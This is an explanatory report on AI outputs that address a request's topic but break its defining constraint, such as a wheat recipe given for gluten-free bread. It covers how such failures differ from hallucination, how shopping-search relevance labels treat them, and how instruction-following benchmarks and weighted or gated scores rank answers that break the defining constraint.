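# Outputs that match a task's topic but break its defining constraint

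## The failure and the terms needed to describe it

An on-topic violation is an output from an AI system that addresses the subject of a request but breaks the request's defining condition. The system can be a search engine, a chatbot or a combination of the two. Researchers have studied parts of the problem under several names, but none has become standard, so this report uses "on-topic violation" as a working label.

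Three invented cases show the pattern. A shopper asks an assistant where to buy wild salmon and gets a link to a well-reviewed farmed fillet, with the price and a cooking tip. Someone who can't eat gluten, a group of proteins in wheat, barley and rye, asks for a gluten-free bread recipe and gets a clear, reliable recipe made with wheat flour. A tenant in Oregon asks how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent and is given the rule for California.

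None of the three people can use the answer they got, even though most of each answer is fine. The salmon really is salmon, the loaf would rise, and California does have rules about rent.

### Topic and constraint

Each of these requests has a topic *t*, such as salmon, bread or notice of a rent increase, and a constraint *c* that the output has to meet, such as wild, gluten-free or valid in Oregon. The request is the pair *q* = (*t*, *c*). *CoDeR* (Yin, Tang and Du, 2026) uses this notation for search queries, and it works just as well for questions to a chatbot.

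An output on the topic can be satisfying, violating, or neutral. A satisfying output meets *c*, like a recipe built on rice flour. A violating output breaks *c*, like a recipe that uses wheat flour. A neutral output neither shows that *c* is met nor breaks it, like a page about how long to let dough rise that never mentions flour. Neutral outputs can still mislead. If a shop listing reads only "fresh salmon fillet", the shopper above may wrongly assume that the fish is wild.

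These labels describe how an output relates to a request. The same wheat recipe violates the request for gluten-free bread but satisfies a request for a chewy white sandwich loaf. Finding on-topic violations therefore requires reading the request as well as the output.

The line between *t* and *c* is partly a matter of choice. If "gluten-free bread" were the topic, there would be no constraint left, and the wheat recipe would count as slightly off-topic. Splitting the request is useful because it separates what the system got right from what it got wrong. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of how well models follow constraints over a conversation, draws the line differently. There, the *task* is what the model should do ("summarize this text"), and the constraint limits how it should do it, in form, style or structure. The constraints that matter most below are often about substance instead, such as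 what is in the bread or whose law applies.

The *defining constraint* is the one whose failure makes the output useless for the request, however good the rest is. An on-topic violation is a failure of that constraint. An output can break other constraints and still be useful. If the baker had also asked for a recipe under 300 words, a gluten-free recipe of 320 words would still make bread the baker can eat.

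### Neighbouring failures

Many things can go wrong with a request for a gluten-free bread recipe, and most of them are not on-topic violations.

| Output | On the topic? | Keeps the constraint? | What the person can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat loaf, complete recipe (on-topic violation) | Yes | No | Nothing, and may bake it by mistake |
| Lamb stew | No | Beside the point | Discard it at a glance |
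| "I can't help with that" | No recipe to judge | No recipe to judge | Ask elsewhere |
| Rice-flour loaf with no baking time | Yes | Yes | Ask for the missing step |
| Rice-flour loaf credited to a cookbook that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Bake it, but not look up the book |

Adding what is missing fixes an incomplete answer, but the wheat recipe has to be replaced, because removing the wheat flour removes the loaf's structure and forces changes to nearly everything else. A refusal leaves the person with nothing, but the person knows it. In a halfway case, the system offers a substitute and labels it, for example by telling a shopper that wild salmon is out of stock and offering a farmed fillet. That output also breaks the constraint, but openly, so the shopper can decide whether to accept it.

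On-topic violations also differ from specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal objective but misses what its author intended. The wheat recipe fails the literal request.

Hallucination is harder to distinguish from an on-topic violation because writers use the word in two ways. In the narrow sense, it means a plausible falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and treats hallucinations as a special case of the errors that a model can make. By that definition, an on-topic violation need not be a hallucination. Suppose that every sentence of the answer to the Oregon tenant names California and reports California's rule correctly. The answer contains no falsehoods, but it doesn't tell the tenant what notice an Oregon landlord must give.

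Without the word "California", that answer would read as a statement about Oregon, and it would be false if the two states' rules differ. Both versions make the same mistake about the constraint, but only the second would contain a falsehood. Similarly, if the wheat recipe is titled "Gluten-free bread", the instructions are sound but the title describes them falsely.

In its wider sense, hallucination includes any departure from what the user asked for. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with real-world facts or has no support in them, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the user's input or with itself. Faithfulness hallucination includes "instruction inconsistency". In the survey's example, the user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital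 of France?" and the model responds that the capital of France is Paris, which is true but doesn't translate the question. Later taxonomies rename the category "task requirement inconsistency" (*HAD*, 2025) and "instruction hallucination" (*HalluScan*, 2026).

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, states the condition formally. If *I*(*q*) is the set of instructions in a query *q*, a faithfulness hallucination occurs when the response fails to satisfy at least one instruction *i* in that set. This definition is too coarse for the present subject because it puts the recipe that runs to 320 words in the same category as the recipe with wheat flour. The wide sense also points towards the wrong remedy, since checking the facts can't fix an answer whose facts are all correct. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" only in its narrow sense.

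A set of categories from Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, makes the difference concrete. The request there is for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on a subject in computer science, chosen so that most of the known work appeared at conferences instead. The prompt also demands that every field be full and forbids added explanation, so a model has no room to report that it can't find ten. Niimi sorts the bad entries by how they go wrong:

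- *Constraint violation*: a real paper of the wrong type, such as a conference paper.
- *Distortion*: a real paper with its details altered so that it looks like a journal article.
- *Fabrication*: a paper that doesn't exist.

In this scheme, a constraint violation can be accurate in every detail, even the page numbers, whereas distortion and fabrication use false information to appear to meet the constraint.

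So truth and compliance need separate measurements. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) count violated instructions separately from whether an answer is correct, hallucinated or an abstention. (Their definition of "correct" also requires the answer to follow all instructions, so the two measurements are not fully separate.) An answer can also be both false and noncompliant. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for one author's birthday, told it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates in three attempts. All three were wrong, and giving any date broke the instruction.

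### Why the failure is hard to notice

Someone skimming a result judges whether it is about the right thing by looking for words from the request, the expected layout, sensible quantities, and a fluent, confident tone. An on-topic violation has nearly all of these because they come with the topic. A lamb stew recipe can be recognized as off topic from its title, but the wheat loaf recipe has a title about bread, a list of ingredients, an oven temperature and a note on storage, and a person who checks those things will find nothing wrong with them.

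A single word some way down the page may reveal the violation, such as "semolina", which is wheat, in a gluten-free recipe, or "Atlantic" on a salmon label, which usually means the fish was farmed. Sometimes no word reveals it, as when a legal answer never names its state. The people who depend on the constraint may also be unable to check it themselves. Someone who learned last week that they have coeliac disease may not know what semolina is, and a tenant who already knew Oregon's rule would have had no reason to ask.

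### How the systems involved work

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Strictly, it works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" gets 0.33, and other words get less. To write, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities, and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the response.

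The user's request is part of the model's starting text, and a constraint in it works by shifting the probabilities of the words that come next. Suppose the request is for a gluten-free bread recipe, and the model has written as far as "500 grams of". In ordinary writing about bread, the next words are very often "bread flour" or "wheat flour", and the word "bread" in the request makes them more likely here too. The phrase "gluten-free" has to shift enough probability from those words to "rice flour" or something like it.

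Developers train such a model in stages. In *pretraining* they run it over billions of words of text and adjust it each time it predicts the next word badly. The pretrained model has absorbed much knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two early failures in which the output relates to the prompt but does not carry it out. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and a request to translate "The small dog" into French produced "The small dog crossed the road."

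*Instruction tuning* is the usual fix. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses and continue the same word-by-word training, but only on the responses, with the instructions as context. The model becomes better at *instruction following*, which means producing output that meets the constraints in its prompt, even for instructions that were not in the collection.

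Next comes training on a reward. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the steps, developers start from a model that can follow instructions, train a second model (the *reward model*) on the human preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. The reward model commonly rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If responses A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

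1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as A's reward increases relative to the other. Each response gets a single number that covers accuracy, tone, completeness and everything else people cared about when comparing responses. A broken constraint can lower that number but isn't scored separately. The preferred response also doesn't have to be good. Jurafsky and Martin show a preference pair about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, in which the preferred response is false. They note that such pairs still seem to help as long as the preferred response is better than the other one.

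For some tasks, a program can replace the human comparison. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers reward the model when a program confirms, for example, that a mathematical answer is right, or that an essay contains the required keywords and runs past 30 sentences. This method can train constraints directly, but when the constraint is formal, the program checks only the form. A few lines of code can count sentences, whereas deciding whether a loaf contains gluten requires knowledge of ingredients.

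Search systems rely on a different piece of machinery. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, as points do on a map. A *retriever* is the part of a search system that scores each document against a query and returns the highest-scoring ones. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, **q** for the query and **d** for the document:

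score(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator cancels out their lengths. Older retrievers apply the same formula to word counts, with extra weight for rare words. In a worked example from Jurafsky and Martin, the query "sweet love" gives the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" a score of 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" a score of 0.078, because only the first contains both query words. The textbook states the simplifying assumption that documents with words like those in the query are the relevant ones. Embeddings don't require identical words, so a query about "cars" can find a page about "automobiles", but the score still measures closeness.

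Retrievers also need to be fast, so many compute an embedding for every document in advance and compare it with the query's embedding only when someone searches. A model that reads the query and the document together judges relevance more accurately, but running it over a whole collection for every search is too slow, so designers tend to use it only to re-order a short list that a faster method has already picked. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the retriever then passes its top documents to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. If those documents are all about wheat bread, the language model has little else to work from.

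Many people who build and test these systems use one large language model (LLM) to grade the output of another. The grading model is called an *LLM judge*. It can mark a single response or pick the better of two, and careful users compare a sample of its marks with those of human experts. Like any other model, the judge works from a prompt, which often includes a list of criteria. If the prompt asks only for an overall mark and leaves out the constraint, the mark may not reflect whether the bread is gluten-free.

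## What makes a constraint the defining one

The writer of a grading prompt has to decide which constraints to include and which of them, if broken, should make the whole answer fail. This is easy for gluten-free bread. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) reproduces a harder case, a query that a real shopper typed into a commercial search engine: "printer for my moms house she needs something simple not too big". The topic is printers, and "simple" and "not too big" are both constraints, but the wording doesn't show which matters more.

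### Three tests

A constraint passes the *deletion test* if removing it from the request greatly changes which answers are acceptable. Removing "gluten-free" from a request for a gluten-free bread recipe makes thousands of failing recipes acceptable, while removing "under 300 words" barely changes the list of good answers. The test is quick, but it picks out too many constraints, so passing it only makes a constraint a candidate for the defining one. For example, removing "burgundy" from "burgundy dress" also makes it a very different search, yet a shopper who asked for burgundy may well buy a dark red dress.

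The *residual-use test* is to imagine an output that fails only this constraint and is otherwise as good as possible, then ask what the requester can still do with it. The requester can still wear the dark red dress to the party, but can't serve the wheat loaf to someone who can't eat gluten. A skilled baker could rework the wheat recipe with other flours, but that is the job the person wanted help with, so it doesn't count as use.

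The *purpose test* is to consider what the requester needs the output for. A farmed fillet will do for someone who wants wild salmon because a recipe calls for it, but not for someone who refuses to buy farmed fish on environmental grounds. Requests rarely state their purpose, but the printer query does. The mother has to be able to use the printer, so "simple" is probably the defining constraint and "not too big" a preference, unless the printer has to fit on one particular shelf.

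A defining constraint is one whose failure leaves the output useless, so the residual-use test takes priority when the tests disagree. The deletion test helps identify candidate constraints, and the purpose test provides the facts needed to judge what use the output still has.

### Where Amazon drew the line

Reddy, Màrquez and colleagues (2022) released 2,621,738 judgements of this kind in *Shopping Queries Dataset*. Annotators working for Amazon judged how well a product answers a search query, covering 130,652 queries in English, Spanish and Japanese. For each pair of query and product, at least three trained annotators read the product page and chose one of four labels, and the majority choice became the official label. The paper also assigns each label a *gain*, the credit a search system earns for showing a product with that label.

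| Label | Meaning | Amazon's example | Gain | Share, full set | Share, harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Meets every specification in the query | A matching bottle for "plastic water bottle 24oz" | 1.0 | 65.20% | 43.72% |
| Substitute | Misses some aspects but can do the same job | Fleece for "sweater" | 0.1 | 21.91% | 34.33% |
| Complement | Doesn't answer the query but goes with something that would | Track pants for "running shoes" | 0.01 | 2.89% | 5.13% |
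| Irrelevant | Unrelated, or fails a central aspect of the query | Socks for "telescope"; wheat flour bread for "gluten-free bread" | 0.0 | 10.00% | 16.82% |

When a product fails part of a search query, Amazon's relevance labels depend on whether it can still serve the shopper's purpose. A fleece returned for "sweater" counts as a functional substitute because it still keeps its wearer warm. Wheat bread returned for "gluten-free bread" gets the lowest label, irrelevant, as do socks returned for "telescope".

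The shares come from the training and public test portions of the data and are not error rates for Amazon's shoppers. The researchers deliberately picked queries that their own systems handled badly, finding some by searching for negations such as "energy bar without nuts", and the harder subset leaves out the easier queries. The 10% also doesn't show how common on-topic violations are, because off-topic products such as the socks and on-topic violations such as the wheat bread share a label. The exact figures vary slightly with the version of the data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), who won the ranking task in the competition Amazon built on the dataset, counted 62.78% Exact and 10.78% Irrelevant in *A Semantic Alignment System for Multilingual Query-Product Retrieval*.

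The gains feed into a standard ranking score called normalized discounted cumulative gain. It gives less credit to products further down the list. In its usual form, a product with gain *g* in position *i* contributes

*g* / log₂(*i* + 1)

and the total is then divided by the total for the best possible order. Suppose a search for gluten-free bread returns three products: a gluten-free loaf (Exact), some gluten-free crackers that the annotators accept as a Substitute, and a wheat loaf (Irrelevant). In that order the total is 1 + 0.063 + 0 = 1.063, which is the best possible, so the score is 1. Move the wheat loaf to the top and the total falls to 0 + 0.631 + 0.05 = 0.681, for a score of 0.64. Swap the wheat loaf for a pair of socks and the score is still 0.64.

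People also disagree most about the line between Substitute and Irrelevant. Reddy and colleagues rechecked 100 cases in each language and agreed with the annotators' label 91% of the time. In about half of the disagreements, the researchers considered the product Irrelevant and the annotators had accepted it as a Substitute. When the researchers reduced the question to Exact or not Exact, agreement rose above 96%. So people can usually see that a product misses something, but they have more trouble deciding whether the miss is, in the paper's words, "fundamental or not for the customer". The sample is small, but Zhang and colleagues also found many apparent mislabellings.

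Tests of language models haven't settled the question either. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models Amazon's four definitions, including the gluten-free example, and had them label 1,000 pairs from the dataset. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 0.609 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common labels equal weight. Some of that shortfall must come from noise in the human labels, and because the score covers all four labels, it doesn't show how well the model separates Substitute from Irrelevant.

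### Four kinds of constraint

Constraints work in different ways, and a checker needs different knowledge for each.

| Kind | Example | What a checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the item | *Wild* salmon | A fact about this particular item, such as where the fish grew up |
| Exclusion | Gluten-*free* bread | Everything in the item, and which of those things count as the excluded one |
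| Place or date that selects a rule | Notice of a rent increase *in Oregon* | Which place and period the answer covers, and what the rule there says |
| Number or limit | Jumpsuit *under $100* | The actual value, its unit, and what counts towards it |

A property can be confirmed by one reliable statement, such as a supplier's record showing that the fish is wild. A single ingredient can break an exclusion, but only a complete list of ingredients can show that an item meets it, and the checker has to recognize the excluded thing under its other names. Whether an output meets a constraint on place or date depends on facts outside the output, so a paragraph about notice periods that is right for one tenant can be useless to a tenant in another place, or wrong a year later.

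Lack of knowledge can also make a checker too strict. *RAIR* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of relevance judgements built from searches on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, describes a query for a lubricant for the sliding door of a Buick GL8. Annotators gave a general-purpose car door lubricant the top mark, but a language model marked it as an explicit mismatch. A checker has to know that a general-purpose lubricant will work on this car's door to judge the match correctly.

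Numerical constraints are the easiest to check, since a program can compare a price with a budget, but they are not the easiest for a search system to satisfy. Xue and colleagues tested how often ranking models chose the better of two products, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. BGE-Reranker-large, an open model built for general search, chose correctly in 89.6% of pairs when the query stated no hard constraint. Its accuracy was 82.4% when the query named a recipient ("jacket for dad"), 64.6% when it excluded something, and 55.6% when it set a price ceiling. Each figure comes from a different set of pairs, so the constraint may not explain the whole drop, and the exclusion figure rests on only 48 pairs. A simple explanation for the price result is that scoring products by relevance does not favour the cheaper of two equally relevant ones. When the researchers trained a small model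 on the rule "price no higher than budget", it scored 94.7% on a separate test of budgets, which included pairs where always picking the cheaper item would fail.

None of these kinds is defining in itself. "Under 300 words" and "under $100" are both limits, but only the second is likely to be defining, since a shopper who has exactly $100 can't buy a $239 jumpsuit. Xue and colleagues tried fixed rankings of attributes, such as price always above colour, and found that they fitted badly with the choices of a panel of language models acting as judges. A model that scored seven attributes separately and combined the scores matched the judges on only 38.8% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The judges instead listed the query's hard constraints, checked both products against each one, and only then weighed style, colour and the other attributes. This evidence is limited because no humans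 verified the judges' choices, the judges' instructions already told them to put constraints first, and the experiment tried only one way of combining attributes. Still, it fits the tests above, which all start from the request.

### What a violating output is worth

Amazon's gain of zero for both the socks and the wheat bread expresses a view about value. Spelled out, the argument for that view runs like this:

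1. An output is worth something to a requester to the extent that it serves the purpose of the request.
2. An output that breaks the defining constraint doesn't serve that purpose, however good the rest is.
3. An off-topic output doesn't serve it either.
4. So a violating output is worth no more than an off-topic one.
5. People discard off-topic outputs at a glance, but they sometimes act on violating outputs because these look right.
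6. Acting on a violating output costs money, time or health.
7. So a violating output can be worth less than an off-topic one.

Together, the last three steps give the output an expected value of −*p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance that the requester acts on the output without noticing the failure and *h* is the resulting harm. In a search for bread, *p* is practically zero for socks but not for a wheat loaf.

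Premise 2 is true by definition, so anyone who rejects step 4 usually has to argue that the constraint wasn't the defining one, or reject premise 1. Premise 1 does leave out a benefit, since a shopper who sees only farmed fillets learns that this shop probably has no wild salmon. But the shopper learns this only by noticing that the fillets are farmed, and the argument is about people who don't notice.

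Premise 5 is an empirical claim, and whether it holds varies from case to case. A price of $239 next to a search for "under $100" is easy to notice, so *p* is close to zero and step 7 no longer follows, though step 4 still holds.

Lu and colleagues take the opposite view of how to order the failures. Their scale has four levels, which they illustrate with the query "burgundy dress". A burgundy dress gets L4, a red one L3, a blue one L2, and a pair of trousers L1. They describe wrong categories as severe failures of the user's experience and wrong attributes as minor ones, and when a product fails in several ways, the worst failure sets the level. By that logic a wheat loaf would presumably get L2 in a search for gluten-free bread, one step above the socks. (Their simpler two-way score counts L1 and L2 alike as irrelevant.)

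This ordering makes sense for the shop, since trousers in a search for dresses make the search engine look broken, while a blue dress might still sell. It's much less convincing for the bread, because it measures how wrong a result looks, and the wheat loaf is a problem because it doesn't look wrong. Lu and colleagues do fairly complain, though, that Amazon's dataset names its label categories without giving detailed rules for the boundaries. The disagreements between Substitute and Irrelevant are what one would expect without such rules.

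Amazon's scale can express step 4 but not step 7, because no gain goes below zero. This affects how systems rank products. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Some Practice for Improving the Search Results of E-commerce*, describe an entry in the same competition that ordered products by expected gain:

*s* = *p*(Exact) + 0.1 × *p*(Substitute) + 0.01 × *p*(Complement)

Suppose a model gives a loaf a 20% chance of being Exact and an 80% chance of being Irrelevant, perhaps because the listing never mentions flour. The loaf then scores 0.2. A product that is certain to be a harmless Substitute scores 0.1, so the loaf ranks above it. If an Irrelevant product scored even −0.25 instead of 0, the loaf would score 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and rank below the Substitute.

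### Requests that strain the argument

Near substitutes are the easiest of the difficult cases. If the fleece serves the sweater's purpose, the constraint it fails isn't defining and the argument doesn't apply. Amazon's gain of 0.1 looks low for a garment that would keep the person warm, but it gives the fleece some credit and still ranks every real sweater above it. A mistake about the purpose matters more here, since a fleece is a poor substitute when the sweater is part of a school uniform.

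"Healthy" causes a different problem, because people can disagree about whether an output meets it. *LORE* (2025), a study of relevance in shopping search, distinguishes a product's inherent attributes from derived ones, which follow from them and usually concern the product's purpose or effect. It treats derived attributes such as style and effect as highly subjective. "Healthy" looks like a derived attribute, since it follows from salt, sugar, fibre and so on, which people weigh differently. It can still be the defining constraint. The argument covers clear failures, such as a bag of boiled sweets offered as a healthy snack, but not a granola bar that one dietitian would recommend and another wouldn't. Knowing the purpose often makes the vague word testable. For someone with high blood pressure, "healthy" may mostly mean low in salt.

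"Best" is vague in another way, since it means having as much of some quality as possible. The grading instructions in *Hint-Augmented Re-ranking* (2025), a study of shopping queries with superlatives, handle this in two steps. A product that misses the basic category or function is irrelevant. Only products that pass that check can be "relevant and best" or "relevant but not best". In a search for the best headphones, a decent but unremarkable pair therefore keeps some value, while a headphone case has none.

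Some requests have two candidates for the defining constraint. If someone with coeliac disease and a milk allergy asks for gluten-free, dairy-free bread, both constraints are defining, and breaking either one makes the loaf useless. *MMShopBench* (2026), a test of shopping assistants built from real logs, scores products in this way: human annotators list the attributes a product must have, and a product that lacks any of them is not a hit. (Later sections call this a gated score.)

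The defining constraint is harder to identify when no product meets both constraints. One test item from Xue and colleagues pairs the query "looking for watch under $30 brown" with a purple watch at $25 and a brown one at $45. In the researchers' hand-made ranking, price comes above colour, so the purple watch is the better match. That suits a shopper with only $30 to spend, but not one who needs a brown watch to go with a suit and would stretch the budget. The query doesn't show which constraint matters more to the shopper, so a chatbot could ask, and a search page could show both watches and mark what each one misses.

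Some requests can't be satisfied, such as one for a gluten-free recipe that uses ordinary wheat flour as its main ingredient. Every recipe on the topic breaks one half of the request or the other, so the argument gives them all a value of zero or less. The useful answer is to say that no such recipe exists, and perhaps to offer a near miss with its failure clearly marked. Amazon's dataset can't test for that answer, because every query in it has at least one result that isn't Irrelevant. Reddy and colleagues note that their ranking score would otherwise be undefined, because it divides by the best possible total, which would be zero. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026), which describes a research competition that draws on the same products and queries, likewise states that each query has at least one relevant item.

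### Two people, the same words

A more general objection is that the importance of a constraint depends on who is asking. Someone with coeliac disease and someone who just doesn't like wheat bread can both type "gluten-free bread". A wheat loaf could make the first person ill, while the second would be disappointed but could eat it. So the same product is Irrelevant for one and a poor Substitute for the other, and the query alone doesn't show which label is correct. Amazon's researchers met the same difficulty with topics, and point out that many people who search for "iPhone" actually want a charger.

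It's true that wording alone doesn't make a constraint defining, but this doesn't contradict the definition. The test is whether the output is useless *for the request*, which depends on who made the request and why. The objection is really about whether a system that sees only the words can act sensibly.

For gluten it can, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If the system treats everyone as if they had coeliac disease, the person who dislikes wheat bread gets a gluten-free loaf, which is what they asked for. If it treats everyone as if gluten were a matter of taste, some people get sick. Suppose a wheat loaf has a small benefit *b* for someone who avoids wheat by taste and does harm *H* to someone with coeliac disease, and a fraction *f* of the people asking have the disease. Showing the wheat loaf to everyone, with no warning, beats showing nothing only if

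(1 − *f*) × *b* > *f* × *H*

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the system should treat the constraint as defining for everyone once *f* exceeds 1 in 101, or just under 1%, even though it may not be defining for most of them.

This reply works best when some output satisfies the constraint and breaking the constraint is dangerous. It gives much weaker support for treating every word in a query as a hard requirement. If a shop has no burgundy dresses, a strict system shows an empty page, even to the many shoppers who would have been happy with dark red. Showing a red dress harms almost no one, so *H* is close to zero and the same inequality favours showing it.

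## How benchmarks and graders score a broken constraint

Most grading schemes for instruction following mark each constraint on a checklist as met or broken, then combine the marks into one score. How they combine the marks determines whether a recipe that contains wheat, when the user asked for one without it, counts as a good answer with one flaw or as a failed answer.

### Shares, perfect scores and priorities

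The simplest method is to count the share of constraints that the outputs meet. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction requests ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, with a two-sentence summary at the end. It yields eight questions, and if even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is "no". The score, which they call the decomposed requirements following ratio, is

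DRFR = Σ *r*ᵢⱼ / Σ *m*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if output *i* meets requirement *j* and 0 otherwise, and *m*ᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction *i*. Every requirement counts equally, so the length of the summary matters as much as whether the text contains hotel reviews at all.

Qin and colleagues had a good reason to prefer this to an overall mark. When three experts graded the same outputs both ways, they agreed more on the separate questions than on a scale from 1 to 5, especially for the harder instructions. Another weakness of the scale here is that the lowest mark is only for a response that is "entirely irrelevant to the query posed", so a wheat loaf would presumably get at least a 2.

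A stricter method gives credit only to outputs that meet every constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that a short program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words". The paper reports both the share of instructions that a model follows and its *prompt-level accuracy*, the share of prompts for which it follows every instruction. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions, but its prompt-level accuracy was only 76.89%.

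The gap widens as constraints accumulate. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, added constraints to a request one at a time, up to five. Their *soft satisfaction rate* is the share of constraints met, and their *hard satisfaction rate* is all-or-nothing. For *m* instructions with *n* constraints each,

HSR = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ × *s*ᵢ₂ × … × *s*ᵢₙ)

where *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the output meets the constraint. A single zero makes the whole product zero. With five constraints, GPT-4 scored 72.3% on the soft rate and 61.9% on the hard one. ChatGLM3-6B, a much smaller model, scored 45.0% and 21.4%, so the choice of rule more than halves its result.

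Scores with the same name can be computed differently. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a prompt-level accuracy, but its formula computes the share of constraints each response meets.

Neither rule distinguishes important constraints from minor ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBench*, tried to do so with 1,000 Chinese instructions whose requirements annotators had marked as primary or secondary. If *A* is the share of secondary requirements that an output meets, its *priority satisfaction* score is

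- 1 if the output meets every primary requirement and 0.5 + 0.5 × *A* is above 0.8,
- 0 otherwise.

The second condition requires meeting more than 60% of the secondary requirements. The researchers based the cut-off on how much failure users said they would tolerate. Of the seven benchmarks in their comparison, only CFBench sets priorities.

A primary requirement isn't always a defining constraint, though. One sample instruction asks for an overview of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, with many conditions on format and length. Its two primary requirements are that the text be about the shooting, which is just the topic, and that it cover the listed aspects, such as cause and impact. If a request were for gluten-free bread, a wheat recipe would fail the priority score only if an annotator had marked "gluten-free" as primary as well as "bread".

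All four benchmarks are now old, and most of the published scores are for models that stronger ones have replaced. *Eureka* (2024) found that the strongest models of the time followed every instruction on 80–82% of IFEval prompts and came close to 100% in some categories. DeepSeek-R1 led the 2025 CFBench results, meeting 90.8% of constraints on average. It met every constraint in 69.9% of its answers and passed the priority rule in 78.3%. Researchers still use the older tests. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on IFEval and FollowBench, as well as on IFBench, a newer, harder set with 58 types of checkable constraint.

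A model could get a perfect IFEval score and still give on-topic answers that break a task's defining constraint, because nearly all of IFEval's 25 constraint types concern wording, length or layout. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The grading program checks only the word count, so an answer within the limit passes even if it names the wrong builder.

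### Two recipes

Suppose a baker asks for a gluten-free bread recipe, and a grader checks ten criteria. The recipe must be for bread, contain no gluten, make one loaf, take under three hours, need no special equipment, give weights in grams, state the oven temperature, explain how to store the loaf, number its steps, and stay under 300 words.

Recipe A meets all of these except that it uses wheat flour. Recipe B uses rice flour, but it runs to 340 words and doesn't number its steps.

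A *gated score* falls to zero when the defining constraint fails. One simple version is

gated score = *g* × (criteria met / all criteria)

where *g* is 1 if the output meets the defining constraint and 0 if it doesn't.

| Scoring rule | Recipe A (wheat) | Recipe B (rice flour) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| CFBench priority rule | 0 | 1 | B |
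| Gated score | 0 | 0.8 | B |

(The CFBench row assumes that "bread" and "no gluten" are the primary requirements. Recipe B then meets six of the eight secondary ones, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, above the cut-off.)

An average score goes up with the number of things a recipe gets right, regardless of which things they are. A system that chose between these two recipes by average score would give the baker the one with wheat. A developer who used the same score as a training reward would push the model towards recipes like A.

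All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only to outputs that meet every requirement. This makes sense when any failure is fatal, for instance when another program has to read the output and will crash on a missing bracket. It also measures how often people get everything they asked for. But if someone asks for a gluten-free recipe with a word limit, a recipe that runs 40 words over gets the same score as one that contains gluten, so the scores can't help anyone choose between two imperfect recipes.

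The gated score puts usability before polish. It ranks the recipe the baker can use, B, first, and B would score higher, at 0.9, if its steps were numbered.

Could a weighted average do the same job? *TOWER* (2024) takes this approach to InFoBench's questions, using a language model to arrange each instruction's questions in a tree and weighting them accordingly instead of counting them equally. In the bread example, give "no gluten" a weight of *w* and every other criterion a weight of 1. The total weight is then *w* + 9, and the scores are

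A = 9 / (*w* + 9)

B = (*w* + 7) / (*w* + 9)

B wins when *w* is greater than 2. In general, the weight has to exceed the number of minor criteria that the safe recipe misses. With a weight of 5, a rice-flour recipe that missed six minor criteria would still lose to the wheat loaf. For any finite weight, the wheat loaf can still win if the checklist is long enough. With equal weights, the penalty for gluten is 1/*n* on a checklist of *n* items, so a more thorough checklist shrinks the penalty.

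The same arithmetic applies to a real example from *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test of LLM judges. The instruction was to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response was "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Human annotators agreed that it had two sentences and correct grammar, but "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain an "e". Averaging the three requirements gives the response two-thirds of the marks, even though it failed the only difficult one.

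Averages across many responses can hide a broken constraint too. Purpura and colleagues tested how well models wrote marketing emails, memos and similar texts under up to 20 constraints. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 77% on formatting constraints overall, but only 7% on an instruction to organize the body into lists using only dashes. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99% on the same instruction.

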